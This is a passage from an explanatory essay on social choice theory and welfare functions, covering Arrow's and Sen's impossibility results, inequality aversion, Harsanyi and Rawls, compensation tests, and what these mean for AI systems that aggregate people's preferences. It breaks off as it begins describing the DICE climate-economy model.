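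Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, went too far when they concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. A town can use the Borda count, or majority voting with a rule for breaking cycles, and get a decision every time. Arrow's own summary was more modest: "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." But the town must choose its rule, and two reasonable rules can pick different policies from the same rankings. An AI system used to report the will of the people would therefore depend on somebody's choice of rule.

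### Why more computing power does not help

Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, used a program to search for rules that satisfy both unanimity and independence. They started with the smallest interesting case, two people and three options. Without ties, each person has six possible rankings, which makes 36 pairs of rankings. A rule assigns one of six combined rankings to each pair, so there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. The program built rules piece by piece and abandoned a partial rule as soon as it violated either condition, so it didn't have to list them all. In less than a second it found the only two rules that satisfy both conditions, one that makes the first person the dictator and one that makes the second person the dictator.

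Tang and Lin then proved by hand that any good rule for more people or more options could be turned into a good rule for the small case. No good rule exists for the small case, so none exists for the larger cases either.

Tang and Lin also ran the search with independence as the only requirement, and only 94 rules met it. Six always give the same ranking, whatever people prefer. Another 84 switch between two rankings that differ in the order of a single pair. The remaining four copy one person's ranking or reverse it. Tang and Lin concluded that independence is mainly responsible for the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, and they generalised the pattern into a new theorem. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) quotes two economists who doubted that anyone could have guessed it "without computational aid". Computers have been very useful in this field, partly by confirming that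 no rule meets certain sets of requirements.

A more intelligent system could not avoid the result, because any program that turns a set of rankings into one ranking is a rule in Arrow's sense, however it works inside. Training chatbots raises a related problem. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, notes that the usual methods compress many people's judgments of a model's answers into a single reward signal, and surveys proofs that such methods can violate desirable conditions for combining preferences.

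A more promising idea is that the AI could know everyone's ranking in advance. Arrow wanted a rule that would work for any rankings because people would have to adopt it before knowing what the rankings were. If the rule only has to handle people's actual rankings, there are no others to compare them with, so independence has no effect and the theorem no longer applies. Samuelson defended the Bergson–Samuelson function in this way. But the remaining conditions give very little guidance. Unanimity, like the Pareto test, leaves the town's three policies unranked, so the AI would know everyone's ranking and still have six possible orders to choose from.

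Rankings don't show how well off people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul favours moving some of Peter's money to him, and Peter opposes it. Their preferences about the transfer would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so the rankings alone can't reveal which of them is poor. Measures of well-being that can be compared between people would supply this information, and they are the main way to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. Grades may also help. If people grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent", ranking the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions, at least with an odd number of people. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone.

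### When the options lie on a line

Suppose the town only has to decide whether to build a low, medium or high flood wall. People will disagree, but somebody who wants a low wall will probably prefer a medium one to a high one. Such preferences are called single-peaked, which means the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side.

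In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting never cycles when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other. An even number of voters can produce an inconsistent result, but adding one fixed imaginary ballot prevents this.

Growth, Ecology and Liberty cannot be placed on such a line, because the middle of three options can never be anybody's last choice, and in the town each policy is somebody's last choice. But suppose that C, after hearing more about floods, still puts Liberty first but now prefers Ecology to Growth. The order Growth, Ecology, Liberty then fits everyone's ranking. Ecology beats both alternatives, so the cycle disappears even though the three groups still have different favourites.

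Some political scientists think that discussion can bring preferences closer to this pattern, and a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues found that it sometimes does. A good AI system might help, perhaps by explaining to people what they disagree about. But policies usually differ in several respects at once, and with two or more independent dimensions, cycles generally become possible again. Somebody could present the town's choice as one between tax levels, which have a natural order, but that would decide which disagreement counted before anyone voted.

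### The prude, the lewd and the book

Arrow's conditions do not set aside any part of life as private. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, begins with the complaint that majority rule is illiberal, since a majority could decide whether you sleep on your back or on your belly. Sen's condition of minimal liberty requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options over which their own preference is final.

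Sen proved that no rule can accept any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, always produce a best option and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. The theorem doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives or require the group's ranking to be transitive, so dropping either condition doesn't avoid the result.

The example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd.

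| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Liberty requires that Prude decide between reading the book and nobody reading it. Prude would rather nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd likewise decides between reading it and nobody reading it, and would rather read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both people would rather have Prude read the book than Lewd, so unanimity requires ranking "Prude" above "Lewd", and every option then ranks below another.

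A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains their odd agreement. Lewd cares more about corrupting Prude than about enjoying the book, while Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in Prude's own hands. An optimiser that looked only for Pareto improvements would take the book from Lewd, who wants to read it, and give it to Prude, who doesn't.

Changing the definition of liberty may not remove the difficulty. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" account, in which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that this account is open to a version of the same paradox.

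### Replies to Sen

Sen thought a unanimous preference should sometimes be overridden, because it matters why people prefer what they do. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, sets out Sen's solution formally. The solution distinguishes people's preferences from the preferences they want counted. A "liberal" is someone who asks to have a preference ignored when it conflicts with other people's choices about their own affairs. If Lewd is a liberal, Lewd's wish to see Prude reading doesn't count, so the counted preferences are no longer unanimous and Lewd gets the book. One liberal in the society is enough to guarantee a solution.

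This is attractive, but it relies on people's restraint. Suzumura allows for liberals who don't know exactly which of their preferences to withdraw and leave the details to a well-informed umpire. An AI might be a good umpire, but it would still need to know which matters were private, and people disagree about that. A society of people who want a say in each other's private lives might also contain no liberals at all.

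Gibbard proposed instead that people can waive their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes these as alienable rights over the options assigned to each person. Prude has the right to refuse the book, but refusing means that Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. A sensible Prude therefore waives the right and reads the book. Unanimity is preserved, and nobody has lost a right by force. The weakness is enforcement, because once Prude has the book, Prude would rather leave it unopened, and having an official check that Prude was reading it would be hard to reconcile with protecting liberty.

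Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't belong in a social ranking. In his view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and any social ranking applies only to what is left. Once Prude declines the book and Lewd picks it up, nothing is left to rank. Sen can fairly object that both people still prefer a different outcome. Nozick explains why liberty should take priority over unanimity, but he doesn't make the two compatible.

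Later theorists developed this approach by treating rights as permitted moves in a game. Each person has a set of actions that others may not prevent, and everyone's actions together determine the outcome. This helps with another puzzle, discovered by Gibbard, in which rights conflict with each other even without the unanimity condition. Two neighbours may each paint their own front door. One wants the doors to match and the other wants them to differ, so whatever the colours, one of them would like to repaint. A social ranking based on their rights would therefore go in a circle, whereas treating the rights as permitted moves leaves each neighbour in control of one door, even if they keep repainting.

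The game version probably comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a right. It also leaves less for an optimiser to do, because a system that respects such rights can design the game but cannot choose the final outcome. The design still affects the outcome. For example, whether the system lets Prude and Lewd sign a binding contract about the book will affect who reads it.

### Liberty as a weight, a constraint or a first priority

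A designer who still wants civil liberties in the objective can include them in three common ways. Suppose the town is considering changes to its policing, and someone has scored each option for prosperity and for liberty.

| Option | Prosperity | Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 80 |
| Street cameras | 90 | 78 |
| Paid informers | 150 | 40 |
| No permits for protests | 20 | 81 |

Cameras bring a large gain for a small loss of liberty, while informers bring a larger gain for a much greater loss. Dropping the permits makes the town slightly freer, but the disruption hurts trade.

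If liberty is a weighted good, the program multiplies the liberty score by a weight, adds the prosperity score and picks the option with the highest total. If it is a constraint, the program rules out every option below a minimum level of liberty and picks the most prosperous of the rest. If it is a first priority, the program compares options on liberty alone and uses prosperity only to break ties.

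| How liberty enters the objective | Option chosen |
|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | Paid informers |
| Weight of 5 | Street cameras |
| Weight of 25 | No change |
| Minimum of 75 | Street cameras |
| Minimum of 79 | No change |
| First priority | No permits for protests |

If liberty is weighed against prosperity, a large enough gain in prosperity can outweigh a loss of liberty, however high the weight on liberty. Installing cameras gains 40 points of prosperity and loses two of liberty, so cameras rank above no change if the weight on liberty is below 20. At a weight of 25 they rank below no change, but they would rank above it if they brought 60 points of prosperity. Defenders of weights can reply that people do make such trade-offs. Most travellers accept a search at the airport, but few would accept one at their own front door for the same small gain in safety.

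A constraint, by contrast, rules out any option below a minimum and gives no credit for liberty above it. With a minimum of 79, the program would reject cameras even if they brought a million points, while with a minimum of 75 it would accept them for a gain of a single point. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise total welfare subject to limits such as a bound on the harm to any individual or group, and tests them on people's preferences on subjects including kidney allocation and food donations. Somebody has to set the bound, as with the council's floor on well-being. Judges do something similar when they decide how much intrusion a right to privacy allows.

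Making liberty the first priority rules out any trade that reduces liberty, however small the loss and however large the gain. It also requires the town to give up any amount of prosperity for a slight increase in liberty, which is why the program drops the permits. A small error in the liberty scores could therefore decide the policy. John Rawls gave liberty this kind of priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but only for a short list of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote, and only in societies that had reached reasonably favourable conditions. These limits make the view much more plausible, but people then have to agree on the list.

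Constraints can also apply to a government's actions rather than to the total amount of liberty. Suppose the police could stop a gang from opening thousands of letters by secretly opening a few hundred. A program that counts opened letters will recommend that the police do so, whether it weighs opened letters against other goals or puts minimising them first, because fewer letters would be opened overall. Nozick's kind of constraint forbids it, because the police may not violate some people's rights even to prevent more violations by others.

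Such a constraint is hard to apply when results are uncertain. Any police force will sometimes arrest an innocent person, so a rule allowing no risk of wrongful arrest would mean having no police. The designer has to allow some risk, and allowing less will usually mean that more guilty people go free.

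## Welfare functions that compare gains and losses between people

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. In 1970 Amartya Sen examined the effect of letting rules also use numbers for each person's well-being, on scales that allow comparison between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using this extra information is the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

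A rule that ranks policies by total well-being meets all five conditions. It accepts any set of numbers, and it never produces a cycle because totals can always be put in order. It agrees with unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It also compares two policies using only people's well-being under those two, which is what independence requires once the rule uses numbers instead of rankings. But ranking policies by the well-being of the worst-off person also meets the conditions, as does multiplying the numbers if they are all positive. Allowing comparisons between people therefore takes the town from having no acceptable rule, as Arrow showed, to having too many. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out, the form of the ranking then depends on which comparisons the information supports.

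### Robbins's objection

Economists gave up such comparisons in the 1930s largely because of Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked a popular argument for taxing the rich. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving it from rich to poor increases total satisfaction.

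Robbins accepted that one person values each extra pound less than the last, but thought no observation could support a comparison of satisfaction between two people. If we disagree about whether A prefers bread or meat, we can ask A or watch A shop. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking is useless, since each may claim to get more. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor who claimed that members of their own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we might find this claim hateful but could not refute it.

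Robbins still accepted comparisons between people for public purposes. He was happy to assume that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction, and objected only to presenting this assumption as a scientific result. Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, says that Robbins wanted value judgements in applied policy work and that later economists forgot this. In a comment from 1938, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), Robbins called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Governments continued to rely on such comparisons. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, notes that economists were inconsistent in accepting progressive taxes and national insurance while rejecting in theory the comparisons behind them.

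Robbins was probably right that no observation determines an exact exchange rate between two people's satisfactions, but evidence can still be relevant. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without having a precise scale for either. In the town, suppose that each of B's points is worth k of anyone else's. Growth has the highest total as long as k is below 1.5, so a council that could establish that k was at most 1.4 would not need the exact figure. Evidence about sickness, stress and sleep might be enough to establish that limit.

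Robbins also objected that even if we could show that a policy increased total satisfaction, we would still have to decide whether increasing the total was the right aim. Better measurement cannot answer this objection. In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) thinks Robbins went too far in concluding from this gap between "is" and "ought" that ethics and economics must be kept apart. Even if a council accepts Mongin's criticism, it still has to choose its aim.

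### Sum, product and minimum

Suppose the town has solved the measurement problem and everyone accepts that a point means the same for A, B and C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 100 | 10 | 40 | 150 | 40,000 | 10 |
| Ecology | 60 | 50 | 20 | 130 | 60,000 | 20 |
| Liberty | 30 | 35 | 45 | 110 | 47,250 | 30 |

Growth has the highest sum, Ecology the highest product and Liberty the highest minimum. All three calculations are correct, and a faster computer would give the same results.

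Utilitarians use the sum, which treats a point as equally valuable whichever group receives it. The product is called the Nash function, after the mathematician John Nash, who used a similar product in a theory of bargaining. It depends on percentage changes, so doubling B's well-being from 10 to 20 raises the score as much as doubling A's from 100 to 200. The minimum, or maximin rule, counts only the worst-off group, so under Growth, what happens to A or C doesn't raise the score.

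In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson published a family of functions, originally for measuring inequality of income, that connects these rules. Applied to well-being, it is

W = (U₁^(1−γ) + … + Uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) is the inequality aversion, the extra importance given to gains for people who are worse off. When γ is 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the sum of the logarithms instead, which ranks policies exactly as the product does. Setting γ to 0 gives the sum, and as γ grows without limit the ranking approaches that of the minimum.

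The value of γ determines how much more a small gain counts when it goes to the worse-off person. Under Growth, A has ten times B's well-being, so a small gain for B counts 10^γ times as much as the same gain for A. That is about three times as much when γ is 0.5, ten times when it is 1 and a hundred times when it is 2.

The raw scores for different values of γ are on different scales, so the next table gives, for each policy, the level of well-being that would produce the same score if all three groups had it.

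| γ | Growth | Ecology | Liberty | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 50.0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | Growth |
| 0.5 | 42.2 | 41.3 | 36.4 | Growth |
| 0.6 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 36.4 | Ecology |
| 1 (product) | 34.2 | 39.1 | 36.2 | Ecology |
| 1.7 | 25.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 | Ecology |
| 1.8 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 35.8 | Liberty |
| No limit (minimum) | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | Liberty |

The best policy changes as γ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and again as it rises from 1.7 to 1.8. The economist Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket helps show how fine these distinctions are. Suppose some well-being is lost when it is moved from A to B. Starting from Growth, a council with a γ of 0.5 would accept a small transfer even if up to 68% of it were lost. With a γ of 0.6, it would accept a loss of up to 75%. Few people could say which of these limits was their own, but the town gets a different policy depending on which one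 the council uses.

The parameter γ also matters in more ordinary decisions. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study how many questions a chatbot should ask before it guesses what a user wants. Questions are a nuisance, but without them the chatbot assumes that everyone shares the majority's tastes. In a test based on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each correct guess added one point and each question subtracted 0.3. Asking four questions gave the highest average score, which is what matters when γ is 0, but served people with unusual tastes badly. The best number rose to nine when γ was 5 and to all ten when it was 10. A company that decides how many questions its chatbot asks is in effect choosing a value of γ, probably without knowing it.

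### Units and zero points

The town's numbers also depend on the scale researchers choose. Suppose a second team agrees with the first about everything group B prefers, but uses a scale that makes each of B's numbers three times as large. A third team keeps the original units but sets zero lower, which adds 30 to each of B's numbers.

| B's numbers | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
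|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Growth | Ecology | Liberty |
| Tripled | Ecology | Ecology | Growth and Liberty tie |
| 30 added | Growth | Growth | Growth |

Tripling B's numbers makes Ecology the best policy by the sum, with 230 points against 180 for Liberty and 170 for Growth. It doesn't affect the ranking by the product, because every product triples. Adding 30 to B's numbers instead raises every sum by 30, which leaves the ranking by the sum unchanged, but it changes the ranking by the product, with 160,000 for Growth, 96,000 for Ecology and 87,750 for Liberty. The town therefore needs a common unit to use the sum. To use the product, it needs a meaningful zero for each group, perhaps the point at which life is barely worth living. To use the minimum, it needs to know who is worse off than whom.

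Relative utilitarianism gives each group's best available policy a score of 1 and its worst a 0, so that every group has the same range, and then adds up the scores. Its choice can change when an option nobody wants is added, which Arrow's independence condition was meant to prevent. In the town, Growth wins with 1.80, ahead of Liberty at 1.63 and Ecology at 1.43. If the town could also do nothing, A, B and C would be left at 0, 10 and 20. No group prefers this to any of the three policies, but including it widens A's range. A's dislike of Liberty is then smaller relative to that range, and Liberty wins with 1.93 to Growth's 1.80.

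A more ambitious approach is to look for a common unit outside people's minds. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) define well-being numbers as comparable when some change to society can be made in larger or smaller amounts, and t units of it raise everyone's number by exactly t. Loaves of bread could be the unit if an extra loaf always meant the same to each person, whatever else that person had. The unit can also be more abstract, such as a proportional increase in everything people consume. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on such comparisons, treats people alike and otherwise follows conditions like Arrow's must add the numbers up.

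This is real progress on Robbins's problem, but it doesn't settle the town's choice, because more than one unit may qualify and different units can give different rankings. Caradonna and Raines show that the ordinary sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product can all be understood as sums in different units, and say that choosing among them requires further economic or normative considerations. They don't claim to have measured what people feel. No common unit exists if society can reach a state in which no change would please everyone, which is the looser kind of zero-sum conflict and the case where the town most needs help.

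### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The economist John Harsanyi thought that reason alone could select the sum. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 concerns gambles, such as an even chance of Growth or Ecology. It assumes that each person values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Society must value gambles in the same way. Finally, if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, society must be indifferent too. Under these assumptions, society's valuation V has the form

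V = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ

plus perhaps a constant, which affects no choice. The a's are weights. With a stronger condition, that society agrees whenever some people prefer a gamble and nobody objects, the weights are all positive.

If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is society. Society's valuation of a gamble can therefore depend only on people's expected utilities. Society must also value an even chance of two outcomes at the average of their values. A function of people's expected utilities that always preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum.

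*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but later writers gave correct ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if society only slightly violates the condition on unanimous preferences, its valuation is still close to a weighted sum.

The theorem creates a serious difficulty for anyone who prefers the product or the minimum. An even chance of Growth or Ecology gives A, B and C expected well-being of 80, 30 and 30, while a safe policy might give them 79, 29 and 29 for certain. If the numbers are expected utilities, every group prefers the gamble. But the worst-off group will have either 10 or 20 after the gamble, 15 on average, and 29 under the safe policy. A planner who maximises the average minimum will therefore impose the safe policy against the preference of all three groups. So will a planner who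 maximises the average product, which is 50,000 under the gamble and 66,439 under the safe policy.

Critics reply that society need not treat gambles as individuals do. In roughly the example that the economist Peter Diamond gave in 1967, an official has a single prize and two equally deserving people to choose between. The equally weighted sum of their welfare is the same whether the official hands the prize to one of them or tosses a coin, but most of us think the coin toss is fairer. This seems a good objection to one of Harsanyi's assumptions, though it is hard to replace that assumption without allowing society to be inconsistent over time.

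The theorem also leaves the weights open. Choosing the a's means comparing people's gains and losses, and a tyrant could put almost all the weight on one person. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out, equal weights require a separate assumption of impartiality, that swapping two people's positions makes no difference to society. Even with equal weights, the units have to be comparable, because tripling B's numbers has the same effect as tripling B's weight.

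Harsanyi had another argument, which builds in impartiality from the start. In it, you choose a policy for the town without knowing which group you will belong to, with an equal chance of each. Your expected well-being is 50 under Growth, 43.3 under Ecology and 36.7 under Liberty. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the policy with the highest average, which is also the one with the highest sum when the population is fixed.

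### What the utilities measure

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that these results don't establish utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem are numbers that describe how people choose between gambles. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, and the theorem doesn't show that these numbers measure that.

This objection can change which policy is chosen in the town. Suppose the table records how well lives go, and that everybody is cautious. Offered an even chance of 100 or 10, they would rather have 40 for certain, although the gamble averages 55. People would choose this way if they maximised the average logarithm of their well-being, and their utilities, in Harsanyi's sense, would then be the logarithms of the numbers in the table. Adding the logarithms ranks policies in the same order as multiplying the original numbers, so Ecology now ranks first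 under Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights. A cautious person who didn't know which group they would belong to would also choose Ecology.

Caradonna and Raines partly defend Harsanyi. They show that if a society's preferences over gambles are varied enough, the only numbers with a common unit are expected utilities, their logarithms and certain mixtures. Harsanyi's utilities are therefore less arbitrary than critics supposed. But the result still allows welfare to be measured by either the sum or the product of utilities, because adding logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying utilities.

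### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians count everyone's well-being but give more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave this view its best-known statement in 1991. A prioritarian transforms each person's well-being with a function that rises ever more slowly, such as a square root or a logarithm, and then adds up the results. Every member of Atkinson's family with a positive, finite γ works this way when applied to well-being.

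Prioritarianism is easily confused with the claim Robbins attacked, that extra money adds less to the well-being of the rich than of the poor. A utilitarian can accept that claim and favour redistributing income because it increases total well-being. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the poor even after accounting for this effect. This seems to capture what many people think about the town, where a point for B under Growth looks more urgent than a point for A. The weakness of prioritarianism is that it doesn't specify how much extra weight to give. Using square roots favours Growth and using logarithms favours Ecology, although both methods are prioritarian.

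In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls went further and argued that people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it, should make the worst position as good as possible. He reasoned that they could not try again if they lost, and that some losses would be intolerable. Harsanyi's thought experiment is similar, but Rawls denied that people should assume an equal chance of being anyone. He applied his principle to goods such as income and opportunity, after securing basic liberties, so the minimum in the town's table is only a rough version of it.

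Harsanyi answered that nobody lives by such a rule. Someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash. The rule also ignores how many other people gain and by how much. It would choose Liberty, which gives A, B and C 30, 35 and 45, over a policy that gave them 29, 80 and 90, because A would get one point less. Rawls's caution is more convincing when the worst outcome is slavery than when it is a slightly lower income. The two arguments start from almost the same imaginary choice, but Harsanyi's favours Growth and Rawls's favours Liberty. Reviewing Rawls in 1973, Arrow doubted that any such exercise could produce consensus: "There cannot be any rule that is completely acceptable to all."

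### Compensation and willingness to pay

Kaldor and Hicks hoped to avoid these arguments by asking only whether the winners could compensate the losers. Their test appears neutral because people put their own monetary value on the change and the analyst only adds up the amounts. Nobody has to say whose happiness matters more, and politicians can deal with the distribution of income separately.

Suppose a city can send an extra police patrol to one of two neighbourhoods with the same number of households. Households in the rich neighbourhood earn £200,000 a year and would each pay £2,000 for the patrol, or 1% of their income. Households in the poor neighbourhood earn £20,000 and would each pay £1,000, or 5%. Under the compensation test, the patrol goes to the rich neighbourhood because each rich household could pay a poor household £1,500 and still benefit, even though the poor households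 would give up five times as large a share of their income for the patrol.

Economists apply this reasoning to policing. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, discusses a review of criminal-justice research by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who observe that a cost-effectiveness analysis would favour moving officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one, a tendency they find troubling. They still defend cost-benefit analysis as a main input to policy because the winners could in principle compensate the losers, and they suggest analysing fairness alongside it. Manski complains that they don't explain how to combine the two analyses.

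The test does compare people, because it counts a pound as equally important whoever holds it. If one household has ten times the income of another, and an extra 1% of income does as much for the well-being of each, adding up pounds gives the richer household's well-being ten times the weight of the poorer one's. Neither a utilitarian nor a prioritarian would choose those weights.

The best defence of the test is that governments approve thousands of projects, so people who lose from one will gain from another, while taxes and benefits correct any imbalance that remains. That may be reasonable where the gains do spread around or the government does pay compensation, but it is a poor defence if the same neighbourhood loses each time. An analyst can also give more weight to money received by the poor. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British government's manual for appraising projects,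 describes weights based on an exponent of 1.3, a value that somebody had to choose. With that exponent, a pound for the poor household counts about twenty times as much as a pound for the rich one, and the patrol goes to the poor neighbourhood.

Even careful money measures of welfare can reverse a decision. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households, one of which has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80% of it on one good. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing that good or another one. If an equal percentage change in consumption counts equally for every household, it is better to tax the rich household's preferred good. A standard money measure uses what each household would need to spend at fixed prices to be equally well off, and it favours taxing the other good, even though neither method gets prices or preferences wrong.

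### Who supplies the function

Samuelson thought society should supply the value judgements, but Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that it hasn't. The US Constitution directs the government to promote "the general Welfare" but doesn't define it, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has clarified it since. Economists who want to compare policies therefore have to assume a welfare function.

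Manski calls many of these functions "pragmatic", including those in his own work. Researchers choose them based on some mixture of guesses about society's values, evidence about what people want, and the need for mathematics they can solve. For example, in most models of optimal income tax since James Mirrlees founded the theory in 1971, people have identical tastes for income and leisure, care only about themselves, and differ only in how much they can earn. Researchers then choose how strongly the function favours equality, which affects the tax rates they recommend. Climate economists similarly choose how much weight to give people in the future. Manski warns that some researchers may pick a function because it supports a policy they already favour.

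The obvious remedy is to find out what people want, which British health policy does in part. Researchers ask people to choose between imaginary states of health, and convert their answers to a scale on which death is 0 and a year in perfect health is 1. The agency that recommends treatments for the National Health Service uses the average answers to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. Manski calls this a remarkable case of a real planner using utilitarian analysis based on evidence. But the surveys don't establish that a year of healthy life should count equally for everyone, or that the agency should use averages.

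People's preferences also include views about other people. Some want more equality even if it leaves them worse off, while others want a particular group to do worse. Manski would let the welfare function reflect the full variety of preferences, whereas many economists leave out both altruism and envy so that a person's share doesn't depend on how much others like them. Counting only the altruistic preferences would be a moral judgement about which preferences deserve respect.

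If surveys also asked people which welfare function they prefer, the answers would differ, and somebody would need another function to combine them. Manski concludes that welfare economics cannot rest entirely on the preferences of the population. "No external social planner exists in a democracy", and the political process need not maximise anything. Manski makes a similar division in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), where values determine what counts as social welfare and science determines what is known about a policy's consequences.

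### The case for stating the function openly

Manski still wants economists to write welfare functions down, because vague words such as "equity" hide disagreements. The computer scientists Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make a stronger case for doing so in machine learning. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* argues that any learning system used on people helps to decide who gets something scarce, such as a loan, a job or a correct diagnosis, so its designers should state whose welfare it promotes and maximise that welfare directly.

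In one example, a school has money to help some students pass a final exam. It trains a program on past records to predict which students the help will benefit, and admits those most likely to benefit. This maximises the number of successes, but ignores who receives the help and how much passing would improve each student's life. Some of the chosen students may not turn up, and others may learn to look like good candidates.

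Designers often regard accuracy as a neutral goal. Rosenfeld and Xu show that maximising it is the same as maximising a particular welfare function, in which everyone gets 1 if the program is right about them and 0 if it is wrong, and everyone has equal weight. A wrong prediction may be trivial for one person and ruinous for another, but this function treats them alike. They propose instead to maximise the average of

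w(x) · u(x, y; π)

where x describes a person, y is the fact the program tries to predict, π is the policy for allocating the scarce good, u is the person's resulting utility and w is the weight that policymakers give that person. Setting every weight to 1 is also a value judgement, they add, because it says that only the total matters.

An advantage of an explicit function is that other people can find its faults. Rosenfeld and Xu list one formula that takes average well-being and subtracts a penalty for inequality, measured by the variance. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the variance, and A's well-being under Growth rises from 100 to 110 while B and C stay the same. The average rises by 3.3 but the penalty rises by 3.6, so the score falls even though A gained and nobody lost. A council that saw this might well reject the formula, but it could hardly do so if the same penalty were hidden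 in a program's training.

Rosenfeld and Xu also suggest working backwards from an existing policy to infer which welfare function it maximises. If the town council chose Ecology after an ordinary debate, it acted as if its inequality aversion lay between 0.5 and 1.8, whatever the councillors said. Politicians who object to putting a number on fairness may therefore already be using one, though a single number may not fit all of a council's decisions.

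Rosenfeld and Xu concede that welfare economics is subjective, needs comparisons between people and relies on a central planner. They say that designers should build systems that let policymakers choose the weights, rather than impose their own beliefs. This division of labour is sensible, but it assumes that some policymakers have the authority to choose. Rosenfeld and Xu's "social planner" may be real or fictitious, and Manski says that a democracy doesn't have one.

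Openness about the weights can also make political agreement harder. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that people often agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Two parties might both vote for Ecology, one to protect B and the other because it likes wetlands. If they first had to agree on a value of γ for an AI system, the vote might never take place. This is a reason to expect legislatures to be slow to provide weights, but I don't think it is a reason to hide them in a system that already has them.

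## Climate-economy models and the choice between growth and ecological stability

Legislatures rarely publish a welfare function, but nearly all governments publish gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Politicians often treat a rise in GDP as success. It would be an easy objective to give an optimiser because statisticians already calculate it.

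GDP weights goods and services by their market prices. As in the compensation test, a pound counts the same whoever spends it. GDP leaves out free time and the work of looking after one's own children. If a country fells a forest, GDP includes the timber but makes no deduction for the lost forest. If a tanker spills oil on the coast, the contract to clean it up adds to GDP.

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, warned in his 1934 report to the Senate that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He pointed out that the total leaves out how income is distributed and how unpleasant it was to earn. In 1962 he added that anyone who calls for more growth should specify what should grow and for what purpose.

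GDP is still a fair clue to welfare as long as nobody bases decisions on it alone, because people in richer countries tend to live longer and be healthier. But a powerful optimiser told to maximise GDP would exploit the cases where production and welfare diverge, since felling a forest, for example, is often an easy way to raise GDP.

### How a climate model finds an optimum

Economists who study climate change use a more careful objective. The best-known model is DICE, built by William Nordhaus. DICE treats the world as one economy. In each five-year period, labour, machines and technology produce output. Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming reduces later output. In the 2016 version, 3°C of warming reduces output by 2.1%. The world can consume the remaining output, invest it in new machines or spend it on cutting emissions.

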